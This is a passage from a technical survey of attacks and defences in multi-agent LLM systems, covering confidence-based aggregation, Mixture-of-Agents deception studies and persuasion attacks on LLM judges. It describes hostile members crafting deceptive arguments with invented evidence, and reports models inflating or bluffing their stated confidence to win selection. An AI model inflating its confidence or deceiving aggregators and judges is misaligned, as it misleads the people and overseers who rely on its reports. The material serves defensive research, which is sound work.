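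The table gives the average accuracy of all members in the complete graph, before and after they exchanged answers. The last column is for Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), the remedy Lee and colleagues propose.

| Questions | Strong and weak models | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.7% to 42.3% | 53.7% to 54.1% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 69.0% to 14.3% | 69.5% to 69.5% |
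| MATH-500, full set | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.6% to 45.5% | 55.7% to 62.1% |
| Five commonsense benchmarks, full sets | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.7% to 34.7% | 46.9% to 48.9% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B | 61.9% to 0.0% | 61.4% to 58.6% |
| HMMT, three attackers | GPT-5.6-sol, no weak model | 57.1% to 5.7% | 57.1% to 53.3% |

The damage varies widely. CP-WBFT lost 12 points on the full commonsense benchmarks with small open models, 55 points on the sample of 30 questions, and all of its accuracy on AIME 2025. Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the rule for adopting answers may. A member adopts a neighbour's answer only if the neighbour's confidence is higher, so an honest member that also reports 1.0 keeps its own answer. Models that report full confidence on easy questions would then be partly protected by accident, while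 models that report lower confidence on hard ones would always adopt the attacker's answer. If this is right, better calibration makes honest members easier to overrule.

Fewer links also reduced the damage in some tests. In a sparser network, where some members do not read the attacker directly, average accuracy on the 30 commonsense questions fell to 37.1% instead of 14.3%.

### Scoring by the reader

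SAC ignores the confidence a sender reports. Instead, each member independently judges the answers it receives, which is a form of receiver-side scoring.

Each member first answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. It then sends the answer, without the score, to its neighbours. A member that receives an answer gets an instruction to solve the problem independently, compare the results, and give the probability that the answer is correct. The designer chooses a number F, the maximum number of unreliable neighbours that any member should have to tolerate. Each member then filters the answers by discarding up to F of those it scored below its own, starting with the lowest. It reads the remaining answers with the scores it gave them and writes a new answer. Its instructions are to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its own answer if it believes that answer is correct.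 The members repeat the exchange for a fixed number of rounds, six in these experiments.

In the planet example, suppose F is 1. Member A scores its own answer (Jupiter) at 0.9, B's answer (also Jupiter) at 0.8 and C's answer (Saturn) at 0.3. A does not receive C's claim to be 99% confident. Two answers score below A's own, so A discards the lower one, C's, and revises its answer after reading only B's.

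The network also needs enough links for the filter to work. If a member has only F neighbours, it may discard all their answers and learn nothing. To ensure that information still spreads after filtering, Lee and colleagues require a property called (F+1)-robustness. This means that for any two separate groups of members, at least one group must contain a member with F+1 or more links to members outside its group. A complete graph of seven members meets this condition for F up to 3. They also prove that every answer a member keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score that member gave to a reliable neighbour. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how well the scores reflect the quality of the answers.

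SAC prevented the collapse in every test in the table. On MATH with the complete graph, a majority vote among the members after the last round was right 80% of the time under SAC and 43% under CP-WBFT. On the 30 commonsense questions, the figures were 83.3% and 16.7%.

Lee and colleagues compared SAC only with CP-WBFT, though a plain vote would have been a harder test. In the HMMT experiment, four of the seven members were right on every problem before they exchanged anything, so a plurality vote on the first answers would have scored 100%. The vote after six rounds of SAC scored 93.3%, so the exchange only lowered accuracy on these problems. SAC helps more when the honest members start out divided, as on MATH-500, where it raised the weak members from 42% to 55% and the strong ones from 68% to 72%.

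SAC also needs many calls to a language model. Each of the n members needs one call for its first answer and two in each of the T rounds, one for scoring and one for revising, which makes n(1 + 2T) calls in total. With seven members and six rounds, one question takes 91 calls, compared with seven for a plain vote.

The attacker still writes the text that the reader scores. Lee and colleagues' argument that a hostile member can no longer inflate its own reliability therefore holds only for the number it used to report. Suppose C, the hostile member, argues for Saturn well enough that A scores its answer at 0.95. That is higher than A's score for its own answer, so the filter cannot remove C's. A instead discards B's answer, which at 0.8 is the only one below its own. A then revises its answer after reading only C's, with a high score beside it and an instruction to prefer high scores.

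The experiments did not test this. An answer to an unrelated question is about the easiest answer for a reader to mark down, and other researchers have shown that deliberately crafted text can raise a language model's score for a bad answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that, even without an attacker, an overconfident member may give low scores to correct neighbours, discard them, and stay wrong.

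### Confidence reported to win selection

A model can also overstate its confidence when its goal is not to make the combined answer wrong. Many systems have room for only a few contributions and choose those with the highest reported confidence, so any model can improve its chance of being chosen by reporting higher confidence.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how language models respond to this incentive. Six members, drawn from two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each found documents for 200 web queries, and the system selected two members per query. The researchers fixed each member's documents and initial confidence, then asked the same model for a final confidence under different payoffs. One version offered no reward, to measure how much the confidence changes when a model simply answers again. Another told the model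 that it would benefit from being one of the two selected.

Without being told to lie, members reported confidence that was 0.218 higher on average with the selection reward than with the neutral version. Among those whose initial confidence was too low for selection, 95.8% now reported enough confidence to cross the cutoff.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) found similar behaviour in a system with one model and one user. The model reports high or low confidence in a task, and the user decides whether to pay the model to do it. The user sees whether the model succeeds only after handing over the task. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not stable in a two-round version of this game. If the user trusts every high report, they will attribute a failure to bad luck, so the model has a reason to bluff on a hard task because failing would not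 hurt its reputation.

They then put a language model in this position and told it its true chance of success on each task, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chances, the game doubled the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, from 0.096 to 0.192. An aggregator could correct a constant gap by subtracting it. The greater loss was that the model's confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its average confidence was 0.285 higher for right answers than for wrong ones without the game, but only 0.139 higher in the game.

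Arghal and colleagues estimate that the bluffing destroyed 68% of what the user would have gained from an honest model. About 71% of that loss was information that the reports no longer contained, so even a user who knew exactly how the model bluffed could not recover it. An aggregator that recalibrates a member's confidence afterward cannot recover such information either.

### Why a scoring rule fails near the cutoff

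The standard way to encourage honest probabilities is a proper scoring rule, which pays a forecaster the most on average when it reports what it believes. Zhou and colleagues used a version of the Brier score:

S = 1 − (r − y)²,

where r is the reported confidence and y is 1 if the answer turns out to be right and 0 if it is wrong. If the member believes that its answer is right with probability q, its expected score is

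1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

The report affects only the last term, so the best report is r = q, and overstating by d worsens the score by d². If the system multiplies the score by η, the penalty is ηd². This works as long as the member optimizes only the score.

Now suppose that selection is worth an extra b to the member, and that it must overstate its confidence by d to be selected. Lying pays whenever

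b > ηd².

A member gets the full benefit as soon as its reported confidence crosses the cutoff, but the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. If a member believes its answer is 60% likely to be right and reports 71% to pass a 70% cutoff, d is 0.11 and d² is 0.0121. With b and η both set to 1, as in the experiments, the member gains 1 from the lie and loses about 0.012. The designer would have to raise η above 82 to deter it. A member that believes 69% needs to add only two percentage points, and deterring it would take an η above 2,500. For any η, a member close enough to the cutoff can gain by lying.

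When b and η both equal 1, the penalty cannot exceed the gain for any model, because d is never more than 1. The models still held back somewhat. When they had to work out the consequences themselves, adding the Brier score reduced the average inflation to 0.070, though 51.6% of the eligible members still crossed the cutoff. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues gave the models a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report, and 75.3% crossed the cutoff. The models may have held back earlier partly because they had not worked out that lying would increase their payoff.

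### Paying members for honest reports

Zhou and colleagues propose a payment rule, the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, that removes this incentive. It changes what a member receives in four ways. First, it deducts the benefit of being selected, so selection alone is worth nothing. Second, it charges a selected member for what the others lose when it takes a place, measured by their reported confidence. Third, it rewards the member if its answer is right, scaled by the value of its place. Fourth, it adds the Brier score, which is meant to make the exact truth the single best report.

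The system audits each answer with a fixed probability, say 30%, whether or not the answer was selected. It divides the payments that depend on correctness by 0.3, so members receive the same amount on average as if it checked every answer.

Suppose there is one place worth 1 and two members. One member's true confidence in its answer is 60%, and the other member reports 70%. If the first reports 71%, it wins the place. Its expected reward for being right is 0.60, but it loses 0.70 for displacing the other member and 0.012 on the Brier score, so it ends up about 0.11 worse off than if it had reported 60%. Zhou and colleagues prove that the honest report has the highest expected payoff for any belief and any reports by the others.

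In the test with the payoff tool, the new rule reduced the share of eligible members that crossed the cutoff from 75.3% to 0.8%. The system chose the same members in the same order as with honest reports on 85.5% of queries, compared with none under the plain Brier score. A simpler rule, which deducts the benefit of selection and awards the Brier score but has no penalty for displacing others, did slightly better on this measure, at 92.5% of queries.

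The charge matters more when members calculate badly, because it increases the loss from a lie that changes the selection. In a simulation that added random errors to members' payoff estimates, the selected members or their order changed in 11.2% of cases under the full rule and 18.6% under the simpler one. When the system misjudged the benefit of selection by 5%, the full rule matched the honest selection only 46.5% of the time, compared with about 15% for the simpler rule. Zhou and colleagues tested neither rule on models that had to work out the payoffs unaided.

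Checking fewer answers makes the payments more erratic. On the web queries, the variance of the payments was 15 times as high with a 10% audit rate as with full checking. On a task about diagnosing database faults, it was 30 times as high. In more than half of the cases, the system audited none of the models.

The proof assumes that each member fixes its answer before it reports its confidence, so it can lie only about the confidence. A hostile member also chooses a wrong answer deliberately, and it benefits if that answer is selected. The system has no information about this benefit and cannot deduct it. In the example above, suppose the first member deliberately gives a wrong answer and still reports 71%. It earns no reward for being right, pays 0.70 for the place, and loses 0.50 on the Brier score, for a total loss of about 1.20. The rule does not stop the attack if a wrong result is worth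 more than that to the attacker, or if the attacker does not care about the payments. Some designers avoid the problem by leaving stated confidence out of the vote.

### Confidence computed from token probabilities

A system can also calculate confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words, without asking the model for a number. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, use entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For one token, the entropy is

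H = −Σ p ln p,

summed over all the tokens that the model could have written. If the model puts 95% on one token and 5% on another, H is 0.20. If it splits its probability evenly between two, H is 0.69. The method takes the tokens with the highest entropy in a message and averages them, and a higher average means lower confidence. The system then either withholds messages below a confidence threshold or attaches the score and tells the readers to discount uncertain messages.

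Zhang and colleagues tested this against hostile members whose messages looked much like honest ones. One kind of attacker moved gradually towards the wrong answer, another hid a short instruction in an otherwise sensible message, and a third encouraged the honest members to disagree. With Llama-3.1-8B and general-knowledge questions, the group scored 65.0% without an attack and averaged 38.8% under the three attacks. Using token entropy raised the score under attack to 52.7%, compared with 39.3% and 32.6% for two defences that look for unusual text. With GPT-4o-mini, entropy raised accuracy under attack from 64.5% to 71.9%.

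The benefit depended strongly on the attack. The Llama group's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 62.8%, close to normal, against the gradual attacker, but only from 40.2% to 46.8% against the attacker that spread disagreement.

Confidence also became less useful for telling hostile members from honest ones as the discussion went on. A measure of this separation, where higher values mean a clearer difference, fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third, as honest members began to repeat what the attacker had written. When the system withheld low-confidence messages from the start, the measure was still 0.75 in the third round.

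Token entropy is harder to falsify than a confidence score written in the text, but only if the system can trust the source of the probabilities. In these experiments, the researchers ran the open models themselves or received the probabilities from the provider, and a hostile member was an ordinary model with hostile instructions. An attacker who controls the machine that runs a member can falsify the probabilities, as well as the internal values that CP-WBFT's hidden-state probe reads, so both become forms of self-reported confidence. The three attacks aimed to make the text look normal, and none tried to make the hostile model's token probabilities look confident.

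### Lowering the honest members' confidence

A hostile member gains relative weight if the honest members report lower confidence. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) studied how easily small changes to a prompt can lower a model's stated confidence. The researchers replaced words with synonyms, introduced typing errors, swapped or removed words, and added word sequences that an automatic search had found to reduce confidence. Their main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, both now old, on general, medical and legal questions.

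The attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30%, though the typical effect was smaller. With random synonyms, swaps and deletions, average confidence fell by 7.6 points across all the models and prompts tested. The attack succeeded on 42.5% of the questions, and confidence fell by 17.6 points on those questions. It also changed 42% of the answers that had been correct. Most of the common defences Obadinma and Zhu tried did not help, and some made matters worse.

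A fall of that size can reverse a weighted vote even if the aggregator caps confidence, because a cap doesn't prevent the other models' weights from falling. Suppose A and B each back Jupiter at 80%, C backs Saturn, and the aggregator adds up log-odds with confidence capped at 90%. Jupiter's two votes add up to 2.77, which beats C's maximum of 2.20. If A and B drop to 62%, their votes add up to 0.98 and Saturn wins.

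Obadinma and Zhu's attacker edits the question or the instructions, which a hostile member cannot do. But if members read one another's answers before reporting their confidence, a hostile member's text becomes part of the honest members' prompts. Obadinma and Zhu did not test whether such text lowers confidence as much as their attacker's edits do. An aggregator can prevent this kind of attack by collecting every member's answer and confidence before any member reads another's answer.

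## Experiments with deceptive text given to a model that writes the final answer

A hostile member of a Mixture-of-Agents (MoA) system can influence the final answer only through the text it writes. In March 2025, Wolf and colleagues used models from 2024 to measure how much damage such a member can do. Other researchers have since tested parts of this problem on newer models.

### The MoA deception study

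Wolf and colleagues used the 3-3-1 layout. In the standard version, WizardLM-2-8x22B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B each filled one place in the first layer and one in the second. A final model, usually Llama-3.1-70B, read the three second-layer texts and wrote the final answer. The researchers made between one and six of the six members in the first two layers deceptive.

The first task was 500 hard questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with four options per question and passages of about 5,000 tokens. The final model did not receive the passage. The honest members received the passage and the right answer, which they had to explain without stating it outright. A promoter got the same instructions with a wrong answer marked as right, so it argued for that answer without being told it was wrong. An opposer was also told which answer to argue against, and it was allowed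 to depart from the passage.

Besides accuracy, Wolf and colleagues report three measures. The deception success rate is the share of questions on which the final model picks the attacker's answer. The recovery rate is the share of questions that the whole system gets right, out of those a model gets wrong without the passage or any help. The corruption rate is the share of questions that the attack turns wrong, out of those an all-honest system gets right. The published corruption figures seem to count only switches to the attacker's answer, because they nearly equal the deception success rate even where accuracy fell much further.

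The second task was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open-ended requests. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a reference answer it wrote itself, and the score is the share of comparisons won, corrected for length. The hostile second-layer members argued that the other members' answers were wrong and could invent evidence.

### What one hostile member achieved

On AlpacaEval, the honest system won 49.2% of comparisons after correction for answer length, against 38.1% for Llama-3.1-70B alone. One hostile member in the second layer, Llama-3.1-405B, cut this to 37.9%, which eliminated the benefit of combining models. The hostile model was much larger than the one writing the final answer. Without the length correction, the win rate fell from 60.2% to 48.1%, still well above the 39.1% for Llama-3.1-70B alone. These win rates measure which answer an evaluator prefers, not which is correct.

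Accuracy fell most on QuALITY, when Wolf and colleagues gave each member a different part of the passage and used Mixtral as the final model. One opposer reduced accuracy to 44.3%. They report the accuracy without an attacker as 92.8% in one place and 97.2% in another, so the fall was either 48.5 or 52.9 points. The final model picked the opposer's answer on 49.6% of questions. The recovery rate was 45.8%, compared with 96.8% for the honest system.

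The table shows how much this result depends on the conditions. In every row, the only hostile member is in the second layer.

| Final model | Passage | Hostile member read the first layer's text | Accuracy, no attacker | One promoter | One opposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | Split | No | 97.2% | 70.2% | 44.3% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Split | Yes | 97.2% | 91.6% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Split | No | 97.2% | 82.6% | 68.5% |
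| Llama-3.1-70B | Split | Yes | 97.2% | 93.2% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Whole | Yes | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Whole | Yes | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Whole | Yes | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% |

The widely quoted 44.3% comes from a test with a split passage, a vulnerable final model and an attacker that ignored the honest text. With the whole passage and Llama-3.1-70B, one opposer, which argued against the right answer, lowered the score by about ten points, while one promoter, which argued for a wrong answer, lowered it by one. Opposers did more damage than promoters in every row.

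When the final model was large, it was also harder to make the system give the attacker's answer than to make it give any wrong answer. With Llama-3.1-405B and one opposer, the system got 8.2% of the questions wrong but gave the attacker's answer on only 3.6%.

### Size, number and position

Larger final models were less affected by deceptive text on QuALITY, but not clearly so on AlpacaEval. One deceptive Mixtral model lowered the AlpacaEval score by 6.2 points when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the final answer, and by 4.5 points when either the 70B or the 405B version did. Wolf and colleagues conclude that using a larger final model may not be enough protection.

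They also conclude that larger attackers do more damage, but their figures only partly support this. The 405B attacker lowered the AlpacaEval score by 11.3 points, but Llama-3.1-8B lowered it by 7.0 and the larger Mixtral model by only 4.5. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of the two smaller attackers may be due to chance.

More attackers did more damage on both tasks. On AlpacaEval, the win rate fell from 48.3% to 43.8%, 38.1% and 24.7% as attackers replaced one, two and all three second-layer members. On QuALITY with the whole passage, two opposers in the first layer and one in the second cut accuracy to 39.2%. Llama-3.1-70B scored 46.2% when it guessed without any help, so it would have done better to ignore the other members.

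The effect of an attacker's position depended on whether it read the honest members' text. When three opposers filled the second layer and read the first layer's honest explanations, accuracy was 64.2%, because some of the true content ended up in what they wrote. When they ignored the explanations, accuracy fell to 9.0%.

An honest second layer gave little protection against opposers in the first. Three first-layer opposers cut accuracy to 23.2%, although every second-layer member had the whole passage and the right answer. The second-layer members' instructions were to take the earlier explanations into account, and they evidently passed on enough of the false arguments to mislead the final model.

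### Divided information

Splitting the passage helps an attacker because an honest member may not have the text that contradicts the attacker's claim. In one published example, the question asks which word does not describe a character called Broderick, and the right answer is "selfish". None of the three first-layer members found Broderick in its part of the passage. In the second layer, one honest member argued for "selfish", and the other considered all four words without choosing one. The deceptive member argued that Broderick was open about his aims, so "manipulative" did not fit. The final model chose "manipulative".

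*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports a similar weakness in groups of GPT-4.1 models that discussed news articles. Each honest member had part of the true evidence, and one hostile member had false information written by GPT-5. In the fully connected group, 58.9% of the final outputs contained the false information. GPT-4.1 recognised every false item when it had the complete article, so the members failed because they lacked the full evidence. After three rounds, the group had kept 19.3% of the critical facts, compared with 46.5% without the hostile member.

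The same effect could arise wherever a system divides a long document or a large search among its models. This saves work, but it means only one model reads each part of the evidence.

### Why synthesis gives one member so much influence

When one of the three members in the second layer was hostile, the researchers had given the other two the correct answer, so a plurality vote of that layer would have been right on every QuALITY question. The losses in the table therefore come from how the system combined the members' outputs. The final model reads the members' arguments instead of counting votes, so two members that agree aren't guaranteed to prevail over one that disagrees.

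Designers accept this because, as *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026) points out, a final model that reads the reasoning behind each answer can side with a correct minority when the majority shares an error. But a hostile member writes its text to resemble the reasoning of a correct minority, and the final model has only the text to judge by.

MoA also keeps no record of which members were right before. Even if a member misled the system on the last hundred questions, its answer to the next one is treated no differently, and an attacker faces no penalty for a failed attempt.

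A hostile argument can also affect the answer even if the final model doesn't fully adopt it. When Wolf and colleagues' system was asked about soil for cacti, the honest members recommended a sandy mix that drains well. The hostile member cited invented research in favour of clay and silt, which hold water. The final answer described the matter as an ongoing debate and suggested a mix with some clay and silt, whereas a vote would have discarded the hostile member's advice entirely.

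Synthesis is safest on questions where the final model needs the least help from the other members. For example, the attack failed when the question was how many eggs are left if someone has 12, drops two and eats five, which the final model could easily check for itself. The hostile member invented a mathematician and a study to argue for 5.8. The final model mentioned the claim, called it irrelevant and answered five.

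### When the final model can check the source

The final model on QuALITY could not see the passage, so Wolf and colleagues' results don't show how much of the damage came from that restriction. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested the effect of source access on newer models. An attacker misled one model, called the worker, and an aggregator answered the question from the worker's report. The five aggregators were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They were wrong on 94.7% to 98.0% of the questions without the source, but made no mistakes on any of the 780 questions when they had it, although the workers were still misled.

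In a related test, thirteen models first answered from a short text and then faced an attacker that claimed expertise and cited evidence. With the text removed, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the wrong answer on 179 of 180 questions, Mistral-Large-3 on 172 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 112. When the text stayed in view, only GPT-3.5-turbo switched, on 90 questions.

These results strongly suggest that QuALITY accuracy would have fallen less if the final model could have read the passage, but they probably overstate how much the passage would have helped. Wang and Mannby used short fictional texts that state the answer outright, and each question had only two options. A hard QuALITY question requires a model to draw conclusions from thousands of words, so it could read the passage and still be misled. The aggregator in the first test also received text from only one worker, so the test does not measure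 how a newer model weighs one deceptive text against two honest ones.

Access to the source may also matter in practice because summaries leave out warning signs. Wang and Mannby planted false records in a file store and had Claude Code, a coding tool, answer questions about it. When Claude Opus 5 read the files itself, it adopted the false claim in 1 of 180 trials. When it delegated the reading to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, which was honest but misled, it adopted the claim in 75 of 180. Opus 5 adopted the claim in 21 of the 96 trials where Haiku's report mentioned the record's missing provenance, and in 54 of the 84 where the report didn't mention it.

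A text's influence also depends on how the system presents it. In a separate comparison, the same false report succeeded in 85% of trials when it arrived as the result of a task that the model reading it had delegated, and in 46% when it arrived as a message from a fellow model. An MoA prompt that presents members' texts as material to build on may therefore give them more influence than one that presents them as claims to check.

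### Newer models with an honest majority

Wang and colleagues, in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, tested newer models against a minority of hostile members. Their systems used six models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.8-27B. A manager model split each task into parts, sent each part to a group of ten members, and summarised their answers. Two members of one group were hostile and worked together.

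To prepare its text, the attacker tested several versions of the hostile answers on its own imitation of the system and had another model judge how much each one changed the summary. It then revised the best versions and repeated the process for 15 rounds.

On news tasks, the attack made the final answer wrong 61% of the time and produced the attacker's chosen answer 49% of the time. The attacker did not know the honest members' answers, the rule for combining them or the manager's model. When the attacker knew the answers and the model but not the rule, it made the final answer wrong 77% of the time.

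Eight honest answers therefore often failed to protect a summary from two hostile ones. Larger groups helped only slightly when the share of hostile members stayed at one in five. One weakness of the study is that GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the tasks, supplied the reference answers and judged whether each attack succeeded. Wolf and colleagues' attackers had no chance to rehearse, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether newer summarisers resist the same text better than the 2024 models did.

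### Defences that discard the odd one out

Wolf and colleagues propose four defences that act on the second layer's texts just before the final answer. None requires known answers or a record of past performance.

**Dropout & Vote** runs the final model once for every possible selection of those texts and takes the most common answer. With members A, B and C, the selections are A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC, so the final model answers seven times. If C is hostile, the three selections without C should give the right answer, and C alone should give the wrong one. The vote then fails only if C also wins in AC, BC and ABC. If C wins each of these with probability p, independently, the vote is right with probability

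1 − p³.

For p = 0.5, the formula predicts 87.5% accuracy. In the hardest QuALITY setting, where C's answer won about half the time, the measured accuracy was only 61%. The formula's assumptions are too optimistic, because an argument that fools a model once will probably fool it again on the same question, and the honest selections are sometimes wrong. The method gives the hostile member a small advantage, since each member appears in just over half of the selections. It doesn't work for free text because it needs answers that can match exactly.

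**Dropout & Cluster** starts with the same seven answers but can handle free text. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard clustering method then divides the answers into two groups. The system discards the smaller group, and the final model writes a new answer from the larger one. This takes eight calls to the final model. The method fails if the hostile member has steered most of the seven answers.

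**Cluster & Filter** has the final model answer only once. It embeds the second-layer texts themselves, divides them into two groups, discards the smaller group, and passes the rest to the final model. With three texts, it nearly always discards the one least like the other two, whether or not any of them is deceptive.

**Cluster & Prompt** gives the final model all the texts and the group each belongs to, without fixing how the model uses the groups.

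The table shows the results with one hostile model in the second layer. In the QuALITY tests, the passage was split and the hostile model ignored the honest text.

| Defence | QuALITY, Mixtral, opposer | QuALITY, Mixtral, promoter | QuALITY, Llama-3.1-70B, opposer | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 70% | 69% | 37.9% |
| Dropout & Vote | 61% | 85% | 82% | Not applicable |
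| Dropout & Cluster | 80% | 94% | 90% | 50.1% |
| Cluster & Filter | 82% | 94% | 90% | 50.2% |
| Cluster & Prompt | 55% | 80% | 77% | Not tested |

Cluster & Filter matched or beat the other methods in every column, and it needs only one call to the final model. Removing the opposer by hand in the hardest setting gave 89.4%, so the automatic filter came within about seven points of perfect filtering. The weak result for Cluster & Prompt suggests that, even with a hint, the final model has trouble discounting a persuasive false argument it has already read.

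The filter works only if the hostile text differs most from the others. If two of the three members in a layer were hostile, their texts would resemble each other and the filter would discard the honest one. An attacker in the first layer could influence all three second-layer texts, leaving no outlier to find. A hostile member could also imitate the honest texts closely enough that the filter removes one of them instead. Wolf and colleagues tested none of these cases, and their attacker did not adapt to the defences. Two defences that search for unusual text helped little or made matters worse in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, where hostile messages looked much like honest ones.

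The filter can also discard an honest member that alone has the right answer, even though synthesis is supposed to preserve that answer. Wolf and colleagues did not measure this loss, because their honest members always had the right answer and they report no test of the defences without an attacker.

### Choosing an existing answer

SecMAS, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, returns the member's answer that most resembles the others instead of writing a summary. The designer sets f, the largest number of hostile members expected among the m members. SecMAS embeds every answer and measures the similarity of each pair. For each answer, it adds up the similarities to the m − f − 2 closest neighbours, then it selects the answer with the highest total. With ten members and f = 2, each score comes from six neighbours. Two colluding members can raise each other's scores, but each still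 needs five honest answers close to its own to score highly.

Against SecMAS, the attacks almost never succeeded, even when the attacker knew the rule and the honest answers and had practiced against both. Without an attack, SecMAS scores averaged 0.88 to 0.90 across the five subject areas, compared with 0.89 for summaries, so choosing an existing answer did not measurably lower scores on these tasks. In the original MoA experiments, however, writing a new answer worked clearly better than selecting one.

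Wang and colleagues also prove that the chosen answer stays close to the correct one if the honest answers do, but the guarantee is loose. With ten members and f = 2, if every honest answer has a similarity of more than 0.95 to the correct one, where 1 is the maximum, the theorem guarantees only that the chosen answer's similarity is above 0.49. For designers who do not know how many members are hostile, Wang and colleagues suggest setting f to m/2 − 1, which is 4 for ten members. The theorem then guarantees practically nothing, so the evidence for this setting comes from the experiments. Setting f too low is worse, because SecMAS became vulnerable with f = 1 and two hostile members.

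SecMAS also cannot protect a layer of three. With m = 3 and f = 1, each answer has zero neighbours to count, so all three answers score zero. A designer would have to add members to the 3-3-1 layout to use SecMAS.

### Changing what the writer reads

*Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* describes a method that keeps one argument for each distinct answer and rewrites them all in the same plain style, so that neither repetition nor polish influences the models that choose among them. If the models choose differently, the method shows each one its chosen answer as a minority view and checks whether it switches to another answer. Models switched away from wrong answers more often than from right ones. Rewriting could remove some of a hostile member's rhetorical advantage, but keeping one argument per answer would give a lone hostile member as much space as an honest majority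 that agrees on an answer.

A designer can also avoid outside members entirely. *VeriMoA* (2025) describes Self-MoA, a variant that draws several answers from one strong model instead of combining answers from different models. This may reduce performance only slightly, because the quality of the members' answers appears to matter more to MoA's results than their diversity. An attacker can no longer supply a third-party member, but one who gains control of the single model controls every answer.

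If most members are hostile, discarding outliers removes the honest members. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) addresses this case by having members take turns writing parts of a single answer, which gives honest members repeated chances to correct it. In a group with three hostile 70B models and two honest 8B models, the method scored 86.1%, compared with 18.1% for a majority vote. The benefit depends heavily on which models are in the group and which are hostile.

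The remaining option is to let the writer check the evidence. In Wang and Mannby's file-store experiments, a system that delegated its reading adopted the false claim in 15 of 40 trials. Requiring the delegated model to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and warning that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. With so few trials, these two results are too close to show which measure works better. When the main model was told to read the record itself, it adopted the claim in none of the 40 trials, but it had to do the reading that delegation was meant to spare it.

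## Experiments with text crafted to win a judge's choice or score

In a system with a judge, a member's influence depends on how the judge rates its text. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between pointwise judging, where the judge scores one answer at a time; pairwise judging, where it picks the better of two; and listwise judging, where it ranks several.

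The system then turns the scores into weights. Under best-of-several selection, the highest-scoring answer gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. A filter, like the one in Self-Anchored Consensus, drops every answer that scores below a threshold. A system can also use the scores themselves as weights in a vote.

Suppose a judge in the planet example scores answers from 1 to 9. It gives 8 to A and 7 to B, which both answer Jupiter, and 6 to C, which answers Saturn. C needs one more point to pass a filter set at 7, and more than two to win best-of-several selection. If the scores are weights in a vote, C loses even with a 9, because Jupiter's two scores add up to 15. Best-of-several selection carries the most risk because it ignores how many members agree.

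Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, argue that scoring has clearly failed when a worse text outscores a better one. Many studies of attacks on judges use a looser standard and count any rise in score as a success. By that standard, a rise from 3 to 4 counts even if the best honest answer scores 8 and still wins.

### Persuasion

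The simplest attack adds a persuasive sentence to an answer, which requires no knowledge of the judge. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, where rhetoric should make no difference. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six benchmarks, and people checked them. Fourteen judge models scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without the added sentence.

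There were seven kinds of appeal. Some claimed that the judge had approved similar reasoning before (consistency), that most people agreed (majority), or that an expert had checked the solution (authority). Others praised the judge (flattery), stressed the writer's effort (reciprocity) or hardship (pity), or suggested that approval suited the judge's role (identity).

Appeals to consistency had the largest effect. They raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average score on one set of competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19 (8%). Across four judges and six benchmarks, they raised the average score in 22 of 24 cases, by 3.55% on average in those cases. Appeals to pity raised it in only seven cases and often lowered it. GPT-4o, the most resistant judge, still gave scores up to 4.2% higher. Appeals to consistency affected the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 more than the 14-billion-parameter version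 on all six benchmarks, so larger judges were not clearly safer. Combining appeals strengthened the effect, and warning the judge in its instructions removed only part of it.

These changes are small. An increase of 3.55% on a score of 3.6 is 0.13 points out of 5, which could decide a near-tie but would not lift a wrong answer above a clearly better one. The judges' ordinary errors were a bigger problem. Even without persuasion, three of the judges gave the wrong solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4, depending on the benchmark.

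Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested a setup closer to an ensemble, because the judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the right answer neutrally, and another argued forcefully for a wrong one. A third copy read both in random order, picked one, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. They repeated this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and length limits from 30 to 300 words.

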